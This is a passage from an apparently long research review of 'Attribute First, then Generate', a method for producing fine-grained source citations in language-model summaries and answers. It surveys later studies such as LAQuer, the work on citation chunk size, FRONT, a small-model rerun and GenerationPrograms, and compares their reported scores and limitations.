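Slobodkin and colleagues also compared their method with one that adds citations after writing. Gemini wrote the text without citations, and then a version of *RARR* that searches the given documents instead of the web cited passages that agreed with or contradicted each sentence. These citations averaged 138 tokens for summaries and 149 for answers, with AutoAIS scores of 67.8 and 50.2. The chain-of-thought version of their method had shorter citations and higher AutoAIS scores, by a narrow margin on summaries and by 39 points on answers.

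This comparison avoids the problem of very long citations, so it is better automatic evidence for selecting first than the comparison with ALCE. But the baseline is weak, because it retains contradicting passages, which can only lower its support score, and 9.6% of the sentences in its answers had no citation. Saxena and colleagues had more success with citing afterwards.

Worledge and colleagues provide some independent support for selecting source text before writing. In one of their systems, GPT-4 assembled an answer from quotations and then condensed it. Of the 776 sentences it produced, 115 (15%) lacked full support from their citations, and two-thirds of those had partial support. When GPT-4 answered without sources and another system added citations afterwards, 520 of 920 sentences (57%) lacked full support. Adding citations afterwards was harder, because GPT-4 could write things that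 none of the available sources contained.

### Fluency and usefulness

The workers rated the chain-of-thought version slightly more fluent than ALCE on summaries and equally fluent on answers, but they found its answers slightly less helpful (4.5 against 4.7). All these ratings are near the top of a five-point scale, so they rule out an obvious loss of quality but show little else.

They also don't cover the step-by-step version, whose automatic scores do show a loss. On summaries, Gemini's ROUGE-L was 16.7 with this version and 19.0 when it wrote the summary directly, without citations. The trained models lost more. Going through the three steps instead of writing directly lowered PRIMERA's score from 19.9 to 16.5 on summaries and from 32.2 to 24.7 on answers. Merging selection with planning raised the answer score only to 27.0. Slobodkin and colleagues suggest that Gemini did better than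 PRIMERA because it is larger and handles long inputs better.

With Gemini, both versions of the method got higher ROUGE-L scores for their answers than direct generation, which scored 33.1. Part of this gain may come from the reference answers, which are all fully supported by their sources, so a method that stays close to its sources is likely to share more words with them. The drop in helpfulness is also a reason not to take the higher ROUGE-L scores as a sign of better answers.

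Slobodkin and colleagues also tested whether it helps to give the model the earlier sentences during fusion, as the step-by-step version does. They took 20 items from each task, kept the plans fixed, and generated the sentences again without that context. About 30% of the 113 sentences were more cohesive with the context, 23% because they referred back to people and things better and 7% because they used better connecting words. The benefit was greater later in the summaries.

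One summary is about the separation of the actors Idina Menzel and Taye Diggs. When the model wrote each sentence without the earlier ones, it began all five with both full names. When it was given the earlier sentences, it wrote "The couple" and "They", but three of the five sentences still mentioned that the pair had appeared together in the musical "Rent". Each group of spans repeated this fact, and the model had little room to drop it because it was instructed to cover every marked span.

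## How later studies tested, criticised and built on the method

In July 2026, Bar-Ilan University's research portal listed 17 citations for the paper by Slobodkin and colleagues. The figure comes from Scopus, which leaves out most preprints, so it understates how many papers mention the method. At least two groups, Dagan's own and one in Beijing, ran the method again.

### Spans that leave out who is meant

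Decontextualization, which means rewriting a statement so that a reader can understand it alone, is the usual remedy for gaps like the one in the Obama example, where the cited span had only "the president". It would replace "the president" with "Obama". But a citation has to keep the source's words, so the system would instead have to cite a second span that names him.

In *LAQuer*, Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) measured how much support goes missing in this way. Hirsch and Slobodkin were criticising their own work, as they had also led the original paper.

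Their main aim was to let readers ask for the source of any part of a sentence. The sentences in their data contained 2.6 facts on average, and a reader who doubts one fact doesn't want the citations for all of them. In LAQuer, the reader highlights some words, such as "They deserve to know what they are eating" in an answer about labelling genetically modified food. A language model first rewrites the highlighted words as a statement that stands alone, replacing "they" with "consumers", and then copies out the source spans that support it. The requirement is

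$$\mathrm{concat}(s_1, \ldots, s_m) \models I(o_1, \ldots, o_n \mid o),$$

where $o_1, \ldots, o_n$ are the highlighted pieces of the text $o$, $I$ is their meaning with the context filled in, and $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ are the source spans. The symbol $\models$ means that the spans together support that meaning.

Hirsch and colleagues reran the chain-of-thought version of "Attribute First, then Generate" on the original test sets. To simulate readers' highlights, they had GPT-4o split the texts into single facts and sampled ten per text. They ran AutoAIS on the facts twice, first as written and then rewritten to stand alone. They themselves also judged 20 examples for each method and task, using the rewritten facts.

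| | AutoAIS, facts as written (%) | AutoAIS, facts standing alone (%) | AIS, facts standing alone (%) | Content words cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries: whole documents | 82.2 | 84.5 | 91.5 | 1,681.6 |
| Summaries: spans found afterwards | 62.5 | 49.7 | 39.0 | 32.0 |
| Summaries: Attribute First | 80.3 | 58.0 | 54.3 | 33.0 |
| Answers: whole documents | 69.5 | 71.0 | 90.9 | 4,636.8 |
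| Answers: spans found afterwards | 65.1 | 65.4 | 59.5 | 38.1 |
| Answers: Attribute First | 88.0 | 83.9 | 53.6 | 43.3 |

In the rows for whole documents, a model wrote the text without citations, and the judge saw every document. In the rows for spans found afterwards, GPT-4o searched those documents for each fact.

For summaries, the method's AutoAIS score fell from 80.3 to 58.0 when the facts were rewritten to stand alone. The score against whole documents rose slightly, so the rewritten facts were no harder to support. The selected spans often lacked the names and other context that the documents contained.

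For answers, AutoAIS fell by only four points, but Hirsch and colleagues themselves judged support to be 53.6%, about 30 points below the automatic score. The sample was small, with a standard error of 8.6 points, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. They report that their judgments followed "similar trends" to the automatic scores, but this is not true for answers. Crowdworkers in the original study had found 94.4% of the answer sentences fully supported, but they judged whole sentences and saw the spans highlighted inside the documents. If that explains much of the difference, the method needs an interface that shows each span in its document.

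The rerun also gives some support to selecting spans first. For summaries, the spans found afterwards were about as long as those from "Attribute First, then Generate" (32 and 33 content words), but they supported fewer of the facts on all three measures. Each later search looked for support for one fact, whereas the method's spans had to cover a whole sentence. For answers, the automatic scores also favoured the method, but human judgments slightly favoured searching afterwards, by less than their margin of error.

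The method maintained the quality of the writing. It had the highest ROUGE-L on both tasks, with 21.1 for summaries and 38.2 for answers, compared with 19.2 and 37.2 for writing directly without citations. Direct writing scored about two points higher on BLEURT-20, which uses a language model to compare meaning rather than wording.

LAQuer could reduce the reading needed to check one fact by 45%. In summaries where people had marked the supporting text, a single fact needed 128 characters of source text, while a whole sentence needed 231.4. Hirsch and colleagues write 278.5 characters and 54%, but in their table 278.5 is the figure for a fact supported by full source sentences. Running LAQuer on the method's summaries shortened the citations from 33 to 15 content words but weakened their support, with AutoAIS for facts standing alone falling from 58.0 to 42.4.

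Selecting the spans in advance does make these searches cheaper. The prompt averaged about 2,800 characters for a summary, compared with 25,700 when GPT-4o searched the full documents. If users ask many questions about the same text, these savings could offset some of the method's higher cost of writing.

### Whether short citations are a mistake

If spans lose support when taken out of context, longer citations may work better. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters and 585 questions and summarization requests about long documents. Each document was divided into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The model was always given the whole document, and only the size of the unit it could cite changed.

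Larger chunks bring in more text, so Wang and colleagues compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text, such as 4 to 7 sentences or 16 to 31. They scored the citations with citation F1, which combines precision (the share of cited chunks that are relevant) and recall (whether the cited chunks together support the statement).

In all 16 combinations of model and amount of text, the best chunk size was larger than the smallest one available, and in 12 of them it was four or eight sentences. Moving from the smallest to the best size raised citation F1 by between 2% and 97%, with a median of 40%. The 97% gain was from 0.393 to 0.773, so in that case the smallest chunks scored about half as high as the best size. The 2% and 97% gains both started from chunks of two sentences. In the eight comparisons that started from single sentences, the gains ranged from 22% to 80%.

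In one example, a model answered correctly but cited only a sentence that introduced "Alberic III", leaving out the following sentences, which contained the relationship that the answer depended on. This is the reverse of the Obama case, since the citation had the name but not the fact. Citing the whole paragraph would have included both.

Part of the gain comes from the way precision counts chunks. If a model cites sixteen sentences one by one and five are relevant, its precision is 31%. If it cites the same passage as two chunks of eight, and each contains at least one relevant sentence, its precision is 100%, although the reader has the same text to read. Wang and colleagues reply that recall does not depend on the chunking, and that it fell at the largest chunk size in 14 of the 16 combinations. That drop shows that very large chunks do harm, but not that single sentences are too small.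 The results for the two largest models are better evidence for that. When they cited 16 to 31 sentences, recall peaked at chunks of eight, so some of the improvement is real.

The scattered citations are also a problem for readers. When models cited 8 to 15 sentences one at a time, they picked about nine per statement, and only 30% to 39% of those were relevant. Wang and colleagues did not measure how long checking took, but they judged 200 statements themselves. Their impression was that they often had to read beyond the shortest citations, while with the longest ones the effort went into finding the relevant part.

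This finding seriously challenges the assumption that the shortest citation is best, but it applies less directly to "Attribute First, then Generate", which cites only the equivalent of two or three source sentences for each sentence it writes. At that length, Llama 70B scored 0.506 with single sentences and 0.588 with pairs, a gain of 16%, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Local attribution aims for one well-chosen sentence, but Wang and colleagues left out statements with a single cited sentence because there was too little to compare.

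Wang and colleagues also did not test selecting passages before writing. Their models wrote and cited in one pass, so a poor citation might mean that the model used the right passage but wrote down the wrong citation number. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate problems of reasoning from problems of citing. The step-by-step version of "Attribute First, then Generate" rules out wrong citation numbers, but the model can still select spans that are too short.

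### Quoting first without fixing the citations

*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer test of selecting first, using a training method called FRONT. The researchers trained Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters to copy out supporting quotes with their document numbers before writing the answer. The training data were about 8,000 answers written by ChatGPT, which also extracted the supporting quotes.

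All the quotes come before the answer, and the answer cites documents by number. Its sentences are not linked to specific quotes, so the design is closer to WebGPT's than to that of "Attribute First, then Generate". Human judges found that 86% to 94% of the smaller model's quotes, depending on the dataset, were in the cited document. Slobodkin and colleagues' string matching would have removed the quotes that were not.

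Huang and colleagues trained comparison models on the same answers without the quotes. They also added a second stage of training to FRONT, in which the model learned to prefer an answer that fits the quotes over a worse answer from a weaker model. Citation F1 for the 7-billion-parameter models was:

| | ASQA | ELI5 | QAMPARI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 65.6 | 41.2 | 21.4 |
| Quotes, then answer | 67.4 | 46.2 | 22.5 |
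| Quotes, then answer, with the second stage | 73.6 | 56.9 | 24.8 |

ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, ELI5 has open questions that call for simple explanations, and QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists.

Quoting first helped on all three datasets, but only by one to five points. The second stage added more than the quotes did, because the models did not always stick to what they had quoted. This suggests that selecting passages first is not enough, and that a system also needs a way to keep its text faithful to them. FRONT does this through training, while "Attribute First, then Generate" gives the model one group of spans at a time.

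### An independent rerun on a small model

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) in Beijing reran the method with a weaker model, the small open Qwen2 7B, as a baseline in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*. They had also planned to use Llama 2 7B, but the method's prompts were too long for it.

When Ding and colleagues tested the method, it failed on 355 of 1,000 ELI5 questions (36%) and 448 of 948 ASQA questions (47%), even with up to five retries. The question totals come from the 2024 preprint of their paper. They don't explain the failures. A likely cause is that a small model often miscopies its spans or breaks the required output format, so the next step has no usable input. Current models would probably fail much less often.

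The scores cover only the questions on which the method succeeded:

| | ELI5: recall | ELI5: precision | ASQA: recall | ASQA: precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citing while writing (ALCE) | 31.1 | 30.1 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| Attribute First | 69.3 | 69.1 | 63.4 | 69.9 |
| Attribute First, with new citations from attention | 81.9 | 64.8 | 87.2 | 60.7 |

The method's citations were much better than ALCE's on ELI5 and somewhat better on ASQA. But its scores exclude the questions on which it failed, some of which may have been hard, while ALCE's scores cover every question. If each failure counted as zero, the method's recall would be about 45 on ELI5, still ahead of ALCE, but about 33 on ASQA, far behind it.

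The last row comes from Ding and colleagues' own technique, which uses attention, a measure of how strongly the model draws on one token when processing another. For each token of the answer, the technique finds the two document tokens that receive the most attention. It then discards isolated matches and cites the passages that contain the rest. When the researchers replaced the method's citations with these, recall rose by 13 points on ELI5 and by 24 on ASQA, but precision fell.

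The original study left open whether the documents contain the support that is missing from the selected spans. In this rerun, they often did. The answers included facts from the retrieved passages that the method had not cited, as one would expect if the model picks up details from the text around its spans. The rerun used a different model and different questions, so the result may not apply to the original news summaries.

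The preprint also reports scores for the answers themselves, which are less encouraging than those in *LAQuer*. On ELI5, the method's answers covered 4.5% of the claims in the reference answers, against 12.4% for ALCE. On ASQA, they contained 35.2% of the expected short answers, against 39.6% for ALCE. With a small model, the method's answers were better supported but left out more of what the question asked for.

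### Replacing the fixed steps with a program

Wan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Hirsch and Dagan, write that pipelines like "Attribute First, then Generate" may be "rigid in their structure". In their system, GenerationPrograms, a model reads the question and the numbered source sentences and writes a short program instead of an answer. Each line of the program produces one sentence of the answer by calling an operation, such as paraphrasing a source sentence, compressing it or fusing it with others, and can include an instruction. For an answer about religious education in public schools, one line fused sentences 6 and 7 "to highlight the historical connection between religion and the advancement of sciences".

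Further model calls then carry out the operations. The source sentences named in a line become the citations for the sentence that line produces. Operations can also be nested, so the model can compress a sentence before fusing it with another.

Wan and colleagues wrongly describe the earlier method as limited to fusing two sentences. Its prompts allow five or six spans in a group, and its worked example on Colombia fuses three. The two methods differ in the choice of operations and in the instructions. The instructions also help a reader see why the model used a source, especially when it cites the same source sentence twice for different facts.

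GenerationPrograms also addresses a weakness in the original fusion step, where the model can take uncited details from the text around its spans. It gives the calls that carry out the operations only the chosen sentences and the instruction. Uncited facts could still enter through the instruction, since the model that wrote it had read everything, but there is much less opportunity for this.

A drawback of GenerationPrograms is that it writes each sentence without access to the others. When Wan and colleagues used it to reconstruct an existing answer about the Ohio River, both sentences said that the river starts in Pittsburgh. Slobodkin and colleagues had seen similar repetition when they left out the earlier sentences during fusion. An automatic judge nevertheless gave GenerationPrograms and ALCE the same coherence score, 3.0 out of 5.

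Wan and colleagues compared their system with ALCE, using GPT-4o for both and having both cite individual source sentences:

| | ASQA | Long-form answers | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citation F1: ALCE | 54.2 | 54.0 | 55.2 |
| Citation F1: GenerationPrograms | 79.4 | 82.8 | 90.0 |
| Match with reference: ALCE | 42.3 | 39.9 | 20.0 |
| Match with reference: GenerationPrograms | 41.0 | 32.3 | 19.3 |

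The match with the reference is measured as the share of expected short answers for ASQA and as ROUGE-L for the other two. The long-form questions are the same 45 that Slobodkin and colleagues used.

The gains in citation quality are large, although some of them come from citing every sentence, whereas ALCE left 16% to 36% of its sentences uncited. The comparison doesn't include "Attribute First, then Generate", so it can't show whether flexible programs produce better citations than fixed steps.

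GenerationPrograms' apparent loss of correctness mostly reflects its style. The loss was largest for long-form answers, where ROUGE-L fell by 7.6 points, but GenerationPrograms tends to write longer answers, which share less wording with the references. A language model that judged correctness directly scored the two systems almost equally, at 86.7 for GenerationPrograms and 87.5 for ALCE. Two human raters compared 25 answers from each system with the references and rated GenerationPrograms higher, at 4.3 to ALCE's 3.8 on a five-point scale.

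Separate operations can also be repaired quickly. Wan and colleagues checked whether the result of each operation followed from its input sentences, and regenerated those that failed. On the long-form questions, only 4.5% of the operations needed this. The repairs raised citation F1 from 82.8 to 85.5 and added 1.8 seconds to an average time of 12.7 seconds. A similar procedure raised ALCE's score more, from 54.0 to 69.3, but it required generating each whole answer five times, and the time rose from 3.7 to 30 seconds. The same kind of check would suit the fusion step of "Attribute First, then Generate", which also has a small, known input for each sentence.

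Wan and colleagues suggest adding decontextualization as an operation in future work, which would again require a citation for each name the model fills in.
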